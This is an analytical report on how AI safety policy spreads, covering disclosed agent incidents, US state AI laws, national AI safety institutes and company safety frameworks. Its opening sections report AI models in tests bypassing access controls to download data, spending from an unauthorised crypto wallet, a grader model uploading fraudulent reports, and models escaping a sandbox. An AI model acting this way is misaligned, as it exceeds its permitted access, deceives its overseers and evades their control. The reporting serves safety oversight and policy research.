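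In one case that OpenAI marked as critical, a government website blocked a model's first request, and the model bypassed the access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The model had questioned several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. A second model, which graded the research task, did not consistently flag the behaviour. In the June case, the model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader model tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

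Another developer could use these reports, for instance by learning from the hospital case to check whether a grader rewards a model that succeeds by breaking a rule, since training will then make the rule-breaking more common. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, thinks this may have happened before the Hugging Face hack.

The number of cases is much less useful than their content, because it depends on how hard a company looks. A company that examined no transcripts would report zero incidents and appear to be the safest. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which the company's model Claude might have reached the internet. The scan found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. It missed some transcripts, and Anthropic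 found a fourth case in August only because it was assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found nothing else as severe.

### Who changed a practice because of them

OpenAI told Forlini that "this and other incidents" had led it to strengthen its security, block models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improve its grading, and extend monitoring for misbehaviour to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic. An organisation that learns from its own failures produces evidence that others might learn from, although this is not itself diffusion.

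The clearest case of one developer learning from another began with OpenAI's July disclosure, before most of the 19 reports were public. OpenAI revealed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment, or sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* credits that disclosure with prompting the company's own investigation and persuading it to harden the sandbox itself. While its evaluations were on hold, Anthropic also built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

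This fits the definition of learning well. Evidence from elsewhere changed a belief (that a sealed sandbox would hold), and the new safeguard addresses the failure that the evidence revealed. Companies have reasons to describe their decisions flatteringly, but one that only wanted to look responsible could have published a statement without changing the sandbox. Anthropic also had its own incidents to learn from, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet when its instructions described an offline simulation. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported in October that the company had cut live web access for internal evaluations. OpenAI made much the same change, and it is hard to say how much either company influenced the other.

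It is more difficult to find a change that someone outside OpenAI made because of one of the 19 cases in particular. That could be a matter of time, as most of them became public only in September and October. It may also be a matter of detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts the causes of an incident into three types:

- System-related causes lie in the model or its making, such as what its training data contained.
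- Contextual causes lie in its surroundings, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.
- Cognitive causes lie in how the model handled the task, such as misunderstanding a request.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that investigators have activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the agent used. Public reports rarely include this much, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems. Another developer would need those details to check whether it has the same problem.

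Outside bodies can fill part of the gap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and METR scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how far it tried to hide what it had done. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In none did the agent take effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the record of its actions. This suggests that agents still leave evidence for monitoring to detect, which is useful to know when deciding whether to invest in it. However, an agent that had successfully hidden its actions would be less likely to appear on the list.

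Mandatory reporting doesn't yet catch many of these near misses. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that a wiki full of AI agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category. States could also share the reports they do receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports securely.

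### Political learning: the shutdown duty

Legislators had much better evidence about which AI laws could pass. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, critics called this "kill switch" technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, returned the next year with SB 53, which did not include the shutdown requirement. CSIS found that later bills in New York, Illinois and Michigan did not include one either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes the wider shift in state bills from liability towards transparency partly to the SB 1047 controversy. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that lawmakers working on AI more generally also returned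 with narrower bills after their broad ones were vetoed.

None of this shows that a shutdown duty would have failed to prevent harm. No developer has ever had to comply with SB 1047, so the only result anyone could observe was political.

The duty to use outside evaluators followed a different path, which CSIS traces through the bills.

| Text | Shutdown duty | Outside evaluators or auditors |
|---|---|---|
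| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Yes | Required |
| California SB 53, as first drafted | No | Not required |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | No | Required |
| California SB 53, as enacted | No | Developer only discloses whether it used them |
| New York RAISE Act, initial version | No | Required |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed | No | Developer only discloses whether it used them |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | No | Required every year |
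| Michigan H.B. 4668, pending in mid-2026 | No | Required |

The disappearance of this clause in California and New York is better evidence of bargaining than of learning. If legislators had learned from SB 1047 that it could not pass, they would have stopped writing it, as they did with the shutdown duty. They kept proposing it, and companies opposed it each time. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes its removal from the New York law to months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence.

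Henderson's *Theorizing Negative Cases of Policy Transfer and Diffusion through Policy Learning* examines cases in which policymakers seriously consider a policy from elsewhere but do not adopt it. It argues that this happens in three ways: something prevents them from learning, something prevents them from putting a lesson into practice, or they learn that the policy is a bad idea. The shutdown duty is closest to the third case, though the lesson was about politics. The evaluator clause in California and New York belongs to the second. The working group that Newsom commissioned after his veto had endorsed third-party evaluation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), so drafters had the advice and the text but lacked the votes or the governor's support.

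Henderson also cites research by Karch, Nicholson-Crotty and Bowman on agreements between American states, which found that scholars who look only at adopted policies underestimate learning from earlier cases. Anyone comparing only the three enacted AI laws would make that mistake, because the shutdown duty appears in none of them and they would not notice it was missing.

The evaluator clause may have survived in Illinois partly because Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers one would expect an audit rule to affect most, did not join the technology industry's fierce lobbying against the bill, which the Stern Center describes. The requirement was also fairly narrow. Auditors check whether a company has kept to its own published framework, which is a smaller job than testing the model independently. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes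 the three laws as an intentionally coordinated set in which each state adds a piece. If so, the Illinois legislators may have been building on the earlier laws without drawing any lesson about how well they worked.

### SB 53 as a way to produce evidence

SB 53 places few restrictions on developers, and its defenders see it mainly as a way to find out what developers do. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, serious harm may arrive first. SB 53 lets developers, who have most of the expertise, choose their safeguards, and requires them to disclose what they chose and the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to check the claims.

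The law's design partly addresses each of the earlier premises. Published frameworks and incident reports reveal some results that developers would otherwise keep private. Because the law does not prescribe specific safeguards, it can stay in force as models change. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and makes a similar case for all three, arguing that mandated transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

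Checking is the weak part of California's SB 53. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify that companies comply, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The public will also see less than the state does. ObjectSecurity, a security company, notes that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and the attorney general will publish only anonymised, aggregated summaries, once a year from 2027. These summaries might show another state that incidents are becoming more common, but they would be unlikely to show which safeguard had failed.

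A year after SB 53 passed, Singer and colleagues found that risks which had been hypothetical were now documented, including models that had exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to databases. They call the law a critical first step and want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also leave open some basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They present no evidence that the law has made any model safer, and it would be early to expect any. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped to lead the 2025 California report, so the assessment comes partly from people who designed the approach.

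Singer and colleagues credit California's SB 53 with inspiring laws in New York and Illinois. When they acted, neither state had evidence of what SB 53 had achieved. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, before any of SB 53's duties had taken effect, and Illinois followed seven months later, before California had published any incident summaries. The two states could have learned only that such a law could pass and that the industry would tolerate it.

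CSIS calls the states laboratories for AI policy, and Illinois requires audits while California and New York do not. Comparing the three states will not show whether audits work, though, because the same few companies are subject to all three laws. If a developer improves its practices because an Illinois auditor found a fault, the improvement will also reach users in California and New York. Volden could compare states because each had its own children and its own insurance rate. To study audits, researchers will have to compare companies instead, for example those just above and just below the $500 million revenue line, or the same companies before and after the audit duty begins in January 2028.

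## Emulation: the spread of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes spread faster than frontier AI laws. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, and a year later an international network had ten members. Few of those governments can have known what an institute would achieve, because no institute had existed long enough to achieve much. They may still have had good reasons to want one, or may have wanted one mainly because Britain and the United States had one.

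### Looking at the adopter

Policymakers who learn examine a policy's effects, while those who emulate look for ways to resemble the government that adopted it. Shipan and Volden illustrate the difference with a child who learns to stay away from a stove by seeing someone burn a hand on it, and another who emulates an older brother by jumping off the garage roof because he did.

*Policy Diffusion* (Gilardi and Wasserfallen, 2017) describes emulation as conforming to a norm. Policymakers come to think of a policy as something a proper government has, and each new adopter strengthens that impression. Emulation can be sensible, because a government can gain from meeting such a norm even if the policy does nothing, much as a job applicant gains from wearing a suit.

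In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and the sociologist Walter Powell asked why organisations in one field grow more alike as the field takes shape. They called this process isomorphism, meaning sameness of form, and attributed it to three kinds of pressure. In *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Harrison (2024) traces the article to observations such as one Powell made in 1979, as a new professor at Yale's management school, when he noticed students changing from jeans and bright colours into white shirts and navy jackets before interviews with consulting firms.

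| Pressure | Where it comes from | Closest mechanism of diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Organisations on which the adopter depends, such as a funder or a government | Coercion |
| Mimetic | The adopter's uncertainty about its goals or methods, which makes a respected organisation's structure a safe choice | Emulation |
| Normative | Professions whose members share a training and move between employers | Emulation, or learning if the professionals bring evidence with them |

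DiMaggio and Powell's categories only loosely match those used in diffusion research. Their coercive pressure is broader than coercion in that research because it includes what a funder merely expects. The table has no row for competition because they treated it as a separate cause of similarity between organisations. It has no row for learning from results because they wanted to explain why organisations become alike even when the shared form does not make them work better.

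One of their own cases shows the pressures working together. WNET, a public television station in New York, lost much of its government funding under the Reagan administration and had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It hired consultants, who recommended the same few models of organisation to their various clients. They advised WNET to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure that would make it seem modern. The station came to resemble other broadcasters, and the change didn't require evidence that top-down stations make better television.

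### Signs of emulation

An official who copied a policy for prestige is unlikely to admit it, so researchers look for signs of this motive in the pattern of adoptions.

The simplest sign of emulation is that governments adopt a policy before it has produced any results. They cannot have learned what the policy achieves, although they may have learned that it is feasible. Early adoption is stronger evidence against learning than for emulation, because a common shock could make governments act just as early.

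Which government a country copies is better evidence of its motive. Emulators copy governments that others admire, so researchers measure emulation by whether leading countries have adopted a policy and by how many countries have. But this evidence is clear only if the most admired government is not also the one with the best results, because otherwise emulators would copy the same government as countries that are learning from success.

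The remaining sign of emulation is speed. Emulation tends to come soon after the leader acts and then fade, as it did among the American cities that restricted smoking. Gilardi and Wasserfallen add that late adopters are more likely to be emulating, because by then so many others have adopted the policy that it is seen as proper. Both can be true if many governments adopt within a short time, because even the last of them then adopt soon after the leader.

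### The first institutes

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a first wave and finds that the British preparations for Bletchley heavily influenced all of them.

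The three institutes had much the same design. Each was a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. Araujo and colleagues think that staying small, expert and free of regulatory duties helped the institutes recruit good researchers and avoid political fights. The institutes did research, worked on standards, and cooperated with companies and other governments. Evaluations were part of all this work, since research produces tests, standards can build on them, and governments that use the same tests can compare results.

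The institutes differed in where they sat in government and in the work they did. Britain placed its institute directly in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the United States placed its own in a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Japan used an information technology agency under its economy ministry. By October 2024 only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The American institute had detailed plans and a draft guide to managing misuse. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development, and it planned to use evaluations from institutes abroad.

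Beyond these three, Araujo and colleagues found bodies that other people grouped with the institutes, some of which had little in common with them.

| Jurisdiction | Body in 2024 | Funding known in 2024 | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024–25 | Evaluations, standards |
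| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Evaluations, standards |
| European Union | AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set it up in 2022 | Research |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Evaluations |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | Research and innovation, evaluations |

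The EU's office fits the pattern least well. It regulates the whole European AI market, and the EU began designing an institution to do this in 2021, two years before Britain had a task force. It counts as an institute mainly because it evaluates models and attends the same meetings as the others.

Britain's institute (AISI) has since become much larger. It puts its budget at £66 million a year. The original £100 million, spread evenly over the seven years to 2030, would have come to about £14 million a year, so the budget may have more than quadrupled. AISI counted over 30 technical staff early on, and DSIT (2026) reports more than 100. DSIT also reports that AISI has tested over 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers. The American institute had about a dozen staff in 2024 and has never approached AISI's size.

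### Applying the signs

The governments that followed Britain acted before there were results to learn from. The British evaluation findings that Araujo and colleagues cite appeared on 20 May 2024. By then Japan had an institute, Canada had announced funding for one, and the American institute was half a year old. These governments could see that Britain had been able to hire leading researchers, such as Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Those hires were evidence that a government could set up an institute, but they left open whether an institute makes AI safer.

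The American case differs because the United States and Britain announced their institutes in the same month, so American officials had no finished British institution to copy. They could have copied the plan, or both governments could have been responding to the same alarm about the same models.

The choice of model is ambiguous because Britain was both the most admired example and the one with the most published work. The Chinese AI Safety Network is more revealing. In September 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that it had little government involvement and no Chinese-language website. They could not tell whether its members would have done the projects on its English site without the network. An organisation set up mainly to inform its own government would presumably describe itself in that government's language. This one seems to have been addressing foreigners, who already knew what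 an AI safety institute was. However, this is only one case, and the network was barely official.

The speed of the spread fits emulation well. The network began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Twenty months later it had added no others. An AISI post from February 2026 lists the same ten, as does its July post, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

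Evidence about the institutes accumulated during those same twenty months. By November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) had credited the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. If results had been driving adoption, one would expect the network to have grown after they came in, but it grew before then and stopped growing afterward.

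Membership is an imperfect count of institutes, however, because a government can be refused membership or can have an institute without joining. Governments outside the network may also have learned that a serious institute is expensive, or that it can do little without access to unreleased models. If they decided against an institute for reasons like these, that would also be learning.

### Need, seats and British help

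Even where governments could not have learned from other institutes' results, emulation is not the only possible explanation for the spread. Governments needed technical expertise. Companies and a few nonprofits began the modern testing of models for dangerous abilities in late 2022 and early 2023, and Araujo and colleagues argue that independent evaluators alone could not keep up with the industry. A public body may get access to models more easily, because companies know that the government could pass a law if they refuse. It may also see sensitive information from other agencies. For these reasons, an official could have come up with something like an institute without a foreign example.

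Practical need explains Britain's institute best, since Britain had no earlier institute to copy and has spent heavily on testing. It is a weaker explanation for Japan's decision to do no research, although a country may sensibly prefer to use tests its allies are developing. It has most trouble explaining why the members are so varied. The United States is home to most of the leading developers and Kenya to none, so their needs cannot have been very similar. Gilardi and Wasserfallen think emulation is particularly important for explaining policies that spread among very different countries.

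Another possible explanation is that governments created institutes to get a seat at the summits. Governments used the first two, at Bletchley and Seoul, to announce news about institutes. Singapore designated its existing Digital Trust Centre as its institute in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. But ministers like to save announcements for summits, so the timing doesn't prove that the summits were the reason.

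A government may also want to join the international network of AI safety institutes for reasons other than wanting to resemble Britain. It may be competing, if it expects the members to shape standards that its own companies will later have to meet and joins so as not to lose out, or emulating, if it mainly wants others to see it taking part. Attendance alone doesn't show which motive a government has.

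A government that only wanted the seat would have little reason to pay for more than a name and a few officials. France, Canada and Singapore have done somewhat more than that. By July 2026 their institutes had each published a paper on how to run evaluations:

- Singapore's explains how to test a whole AI system, with the tools and settings that people will actually use, as opposed to the model alone.
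- Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while holding back details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard.
- France's advises evaluators with little time or money to work out which decision a test will inform, and then to start with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

These papers are about method and do not show that any of the three institutes has tested an unreleased frontier model. They do suggest that the institutes employ people who understand the subject. But a member that valued its seat in the network would also write papers for it.

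The last alternative explanation to emulation is help from Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that other countries set up similar organisations "often with UK assistance". Britain signed a partnership on AI safety science with Canada in May 2024, and it publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use. This resembles the normative pressure that DiMaggio and Powell described, with British officials in the role of WNET's consultants. The institutes also recruited from a small professional world. The British institute's leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and the American institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback.

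In early 2024, Britain could teach other governments a good deal about hiring testers and running tests, but it could offer very little evidence that the tests made AI safer. A government that Britain helped could therefore become competent at testing without having learned that testing works. The help still matters for what happens later, because an institute can run tests with Inspect but not with only a copied organisation chart.

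Need alone seems enough to explain the British institute. The institutes that followed within six months most likely arose from a mixture of British encouragement and the wish to have what Britain had, with need giving officials a sincere justification. The evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Cabinet papers from Tokyo, Ottawa or Singapore might, if they recorded what officials thought an institute would do and whether anyone proposed a cheaper alternative, such as paying the nonprofits that already ran tests.

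### What the renamings changed

In 2025 the British institute, the American institute and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names. A name is the easiest part of an institution to copy and to change. If governments had adopted little more than the name, the work should have changed or shrunk after the renaming.

Britain was the first to rename its institute. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in the department covered.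 Kyle also created a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

The written statement in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) says the team had "always" had these priorities. This claim has independent support. Four months earlier, Araujo and colleagues had reported complaints that the first institutes specialised too narrowly and might neglect fairness and bias. When the institute was renamed, it ruled out work that it had done little of before.

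The institute continued the work that people most associate with the word "safety", the study of AI systems that might act against their makers' intentions. AISI still lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and control (how to oversee systems that may not) among its research areas. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, the AI minister said that the institute was studying whether models could evade human control. The institute also supports the Alignment Project, a consortium providing up to £27 million to outside researchers. Its staff multiplied over roughly the same period. The main changes were a new crime team and a different way of explaining the institute to the public.

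The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, but the institute's work continued for some time. NIST (2026) reports that CAISI hosted the network's meeting in San Diego that December and released draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, and the network's own guidance builds on that draft. NIST also says that CAISI will advocate for American interests in the network.

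By November 2026 the American institute was in a worse position. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes a "tiny" body that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The institute was already very small in 2024. The end of publication matters more, because a technical institute with no regulatory power has influence mainly through work that others can read and check. Reporting to the White House also reduces the institute's distance from politics, which Araujo and colleagues saw as an advantage of the design. These changes did not follow from the new name, since an American government could have made them while keeping the word "safety", just as Britain could have cut its institute without renaming it.

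Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes within four months of each other. This looks like copying, but both governments could also have been responding to Donald Trump, who had recently returned to office with a different view of AI policy from his predecessor's.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), a British government press release, links the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and names Britain as the network's coordinator. Evaluation had been central to the institutes' work from the start, so the new name describes what the members already did together. Dropping "institutes" from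 the name also makes it easier for members without a dedicated institute to belong. The members completed their first joint guidance in 2026.

Canada and Singapore still used the name "AI safety institute" in July 2026, more than a year after the two governments that made it prestigious had abandoned it. If they had been following the fashion, they would probably have changed the name too. They may have followed the usual course of emulation, in which the follower copies early and then stops watching the leader, but it is equally plausible that their officials found the name accurate and saw no reason to change it.

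Access to models before release is the hardest part of an institute to copy. A government can take another institute's name, mandate and software from its website, but only developers can give it access to their models. Araujo and colleagues doubted that the bodies in Japan, Canada or the EU had enough access, money and talent to work at the frontier alone. Even the British institute depends on developers' goodwill. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, it has no legal power to demand a model, and in autumn 2026 it lost its early access for 17 days after the White House intervened.

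## Competition: how companies took up each other's safety frameworks

A company that holds back a model until it has better safeguards may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that releases its own model sooner. Companies therefore have to consider their rivals before they adopt a safety practice, whereas a government loses little by setting up an AI safety institute when its neighbours have none.

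Competition spreads a practice if buyers come to expect it and a company without it looks careless. It stops a practice from spreading if a company that adopts it alone loses business. Small towns feared this kind of loss when they considered banning smoking in restaurants. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of practice. A large developer gives up little by publishing a document, but it could lose its place at the frontier by promising to stop training.

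### When adopting pays

A small model shows how competition can push either way. Suppose that two companies are each deciding whether to adopt a safety practice. Adopting brings a gain in reputation, r, and costs c. If the rival does not adopt, the adopter also loses d, for instance because its model comes out later. The rival adopts with probability p. The expected gain from adopting is

r − c − (1 − p) × d

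so adopting pays when

p > 1 − (r − c)/d

If r is 3, c is 2 and d is 4, the threshold is 0.75, so a company will adopt only if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will too. These numbers, like all the numbers in this model, are invented. If neither company is that confident, neither adopts, although each would be better off if both did. One company can help by adopting first, since its rival then has no more reason to wait. A joint promise can also help, because it raises both companies' confidence.

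This version assumes that nobody gains what the adopter loses. That is reasonable if customers wait for the delayed model. If they buy from the rival instead, not adopting becomes more attractive.

| Company's choice | Payoff if the rival adopts | Payoff if the rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 1 | −3 |
| Stay out, if nobody gains what an adopter loses | 0 | 0 |
| Stay out, if the rival gains all that an adopter loses | 4 | 0 |

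With the last row in force, staying out is worth p × d on average, so adopting pays only when

r − c − (1 − p) × d > p × d

which simplifies to r − c > d. The probability p has dropped out. With the same numbers, 1 is less than 4, so neither company adopts however sure it is of the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and example alone cannot tip the field, because a company that goes first gives its rival customers and no reason to follow. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than 3 for staying out.

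Real cases probably lie in between. If the rival gains a share s of what the adopter loses, the threshold for p becomes (1 − (r − c)/d)/(1 − s). At a share of 20%, a company needs to be about 94% confident in its rival, and at 25% or more, no amount of confidence is enough.

The model simplifies by treating r as fixed, though the first company to adopt a practice may win praise for it while the tenth may only avoid awkward questions. The model still gives a prediction about frameworks, which combine practices that place different burdens on a company. Practices with little burden, for which d is close to zero, should spread easily, while more burdensome ones should spread less or come with exceptions for what rivals do.

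### From one framework to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. Under the policy, the company promised stronger safeguards whenever its models reached certain levels of ability. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 and above for more dangerous ones. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul.

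The sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and the four that joined later, promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Companies seem to have taken the deadline seriously. Google DeepMind released a second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, and Meta published its first in the same week.

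Seventeen of the twenty signatories had no framework when the summit opened. By December 2025, nine of those seventeen had published one: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had published nothing by then. Three are Chinese (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI), and the others are Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral AI in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. One or more of the eight may have published a framework during 2026.

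Some of these gaps are easy to explain. Inflection lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and stopped competing at the frontier, so it had little reason to make new commitments. Others are harder to explain. The Technology Innovation Institute and G42 are both based in Abu Dhabi, but only G42 published a framework, so location alone does not explain the difference. One explanation consistent with the model is that the companies that did not publish stood to gain less reputation from a framework, perhaps because their customers did not ask for one, but nobody has shown this.

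### What later adopters kept

METR first compared company frameworks in August 2024, when it looked for elements shared by those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and nine elements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine, as expected, because METR began its list with their frameworks. The nine companies added later are more informative about how the elements spread.

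| Element | Later frameworks that include it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 9 |
| Internal or external accountability | 9 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 8 |
| Capability thresholds | 6 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 6 |
| Set times for evaluations | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 4 |

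The pattern roughly fits the model's prediction. Every company included the elements that are easy to promise, such as plans to update the policy, but only six of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting both deployment and development. The other six omit at least one of these two halts, both of which are in the Seoul commitments.

Nearly every company kept security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), although it is expensive. Protecting the weights also protects a company's most valuable property from competitors, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it. Elicitation, or trying to draw out a model's abilities, costs far less than a pause, yet most of the later companies dropped it. Customers and journalists can see whether a company has a framework much more easily than they can see how hard it worked on elicitation, so a company may gain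 little reputation from doing it well.

Companies adapted the frameworks, changing which risks they covered and how they defined thresholds. METR found that Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs instead of the catastrophic risks that most others emphasise. Every company except Cohere covers chemical or biological weapons, but only six cover the automation of AI research. Magic and xAI rely heavily on benchmark scores to define their thresholds, whereas most others describe theirs in words.

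The companies' thresholds for biological weapons use similar wording. Anthropic's is about helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's is about helping anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's mentions actors with a scientific or technical education. G42's refers to someone with only introductory biology experience. The similarity suggests a common source, but not necessarily Anthropic, because the companies consulted many of the same experts.

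OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's dangerous release does not make OpenAI's own model look safer. If a company compared its model with whatever is already on the market, each careless release would make the next model less likely to count as dangerous.

METR recorded whether each framework included an element, but not how good the framework was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the quality of all twelve on 65 criteria.

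### Was it a race to the top?

"Race to the top" is Anthropic's name for the idea that companies will compete to improve their safeguards if the incentives are right. The phrase implies that Anthropic's safety policy caused other companies to write theirs, that they did so because of rivalry, and that rivalry then improved the policies' content.

There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced other companies' safety frameworks. Two close competitors published similar documents within eight months of Anthropic's. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But these companies shared other influences. METR had developed the idea of such frameworks and was promoting it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had promised the White House in July 2023 to test models before release.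 Before the Bletchley summit that November, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. OpenAI might have written something similar without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later and in a different form.

It is harder to show that rivalry was the motive. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which compete most directly with Anthropic, moved first, as one would expect if it were. The nine later adopters fit that explanation less well. All nine had signed the Seoul commitments, as had every other company on METR's list that had published a framework. METR built the list around the signatories, so it may miss others. Still, for companies such as Naver and G42, a public promise to governments with a deadline is a simpler explanation than fear of losing business to Anthropic.

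The Seoul commitments could also have worked through competition. In the version of the model where p matters, a joint promise makes each company more confident that rivals will adopt. That would explain why so many companies published frameworks after the summit and so few before it. But emulation would produce the same burst, because a company may want to be seen among the leading developers. Adoption dates cannot separate the two explanations, but board papers might, if they show whether companies worried about their costs relative to rivals or only about being absent from the list.

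Evidence on the frameworks' content is mixed. Anthropic (2026) reports that some companies have installed classifiers similar to its own, which detect and block dangerous requests related to biological weapons. This is better evidence of a race on safety than a published document is, because classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block harmless requests. But OpenAI moved in the other direction in its April 2025 revision, which took persuasion out of the framework, left it to other policies, and added a clause about what the company would do if a rival were less careful.

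### What Anthropic thought had worked

In February 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten version of the policy and its own assessment of the previous two and a half years. In the assessment, the company described four hopes it had held in 2023.

- The policy would force Anthropic to treat safeguards as requirements for launching and training models.
- Other companies would adopt similar policies, which might become industry standards or shape laws.
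- Capability thresholds would create agreement about risk, because crossing one would give Anthropic evidence to show to companies and governments.
- By the time safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would be ready to help.

Anthropic judged that the first two had largely come true. To meet its ASL-3 standard, it built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated those safeguards in May 2025. It credited its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and with informing the laws that require them. It said both companies followed "within a few months", but Google DeepMind took eight months.

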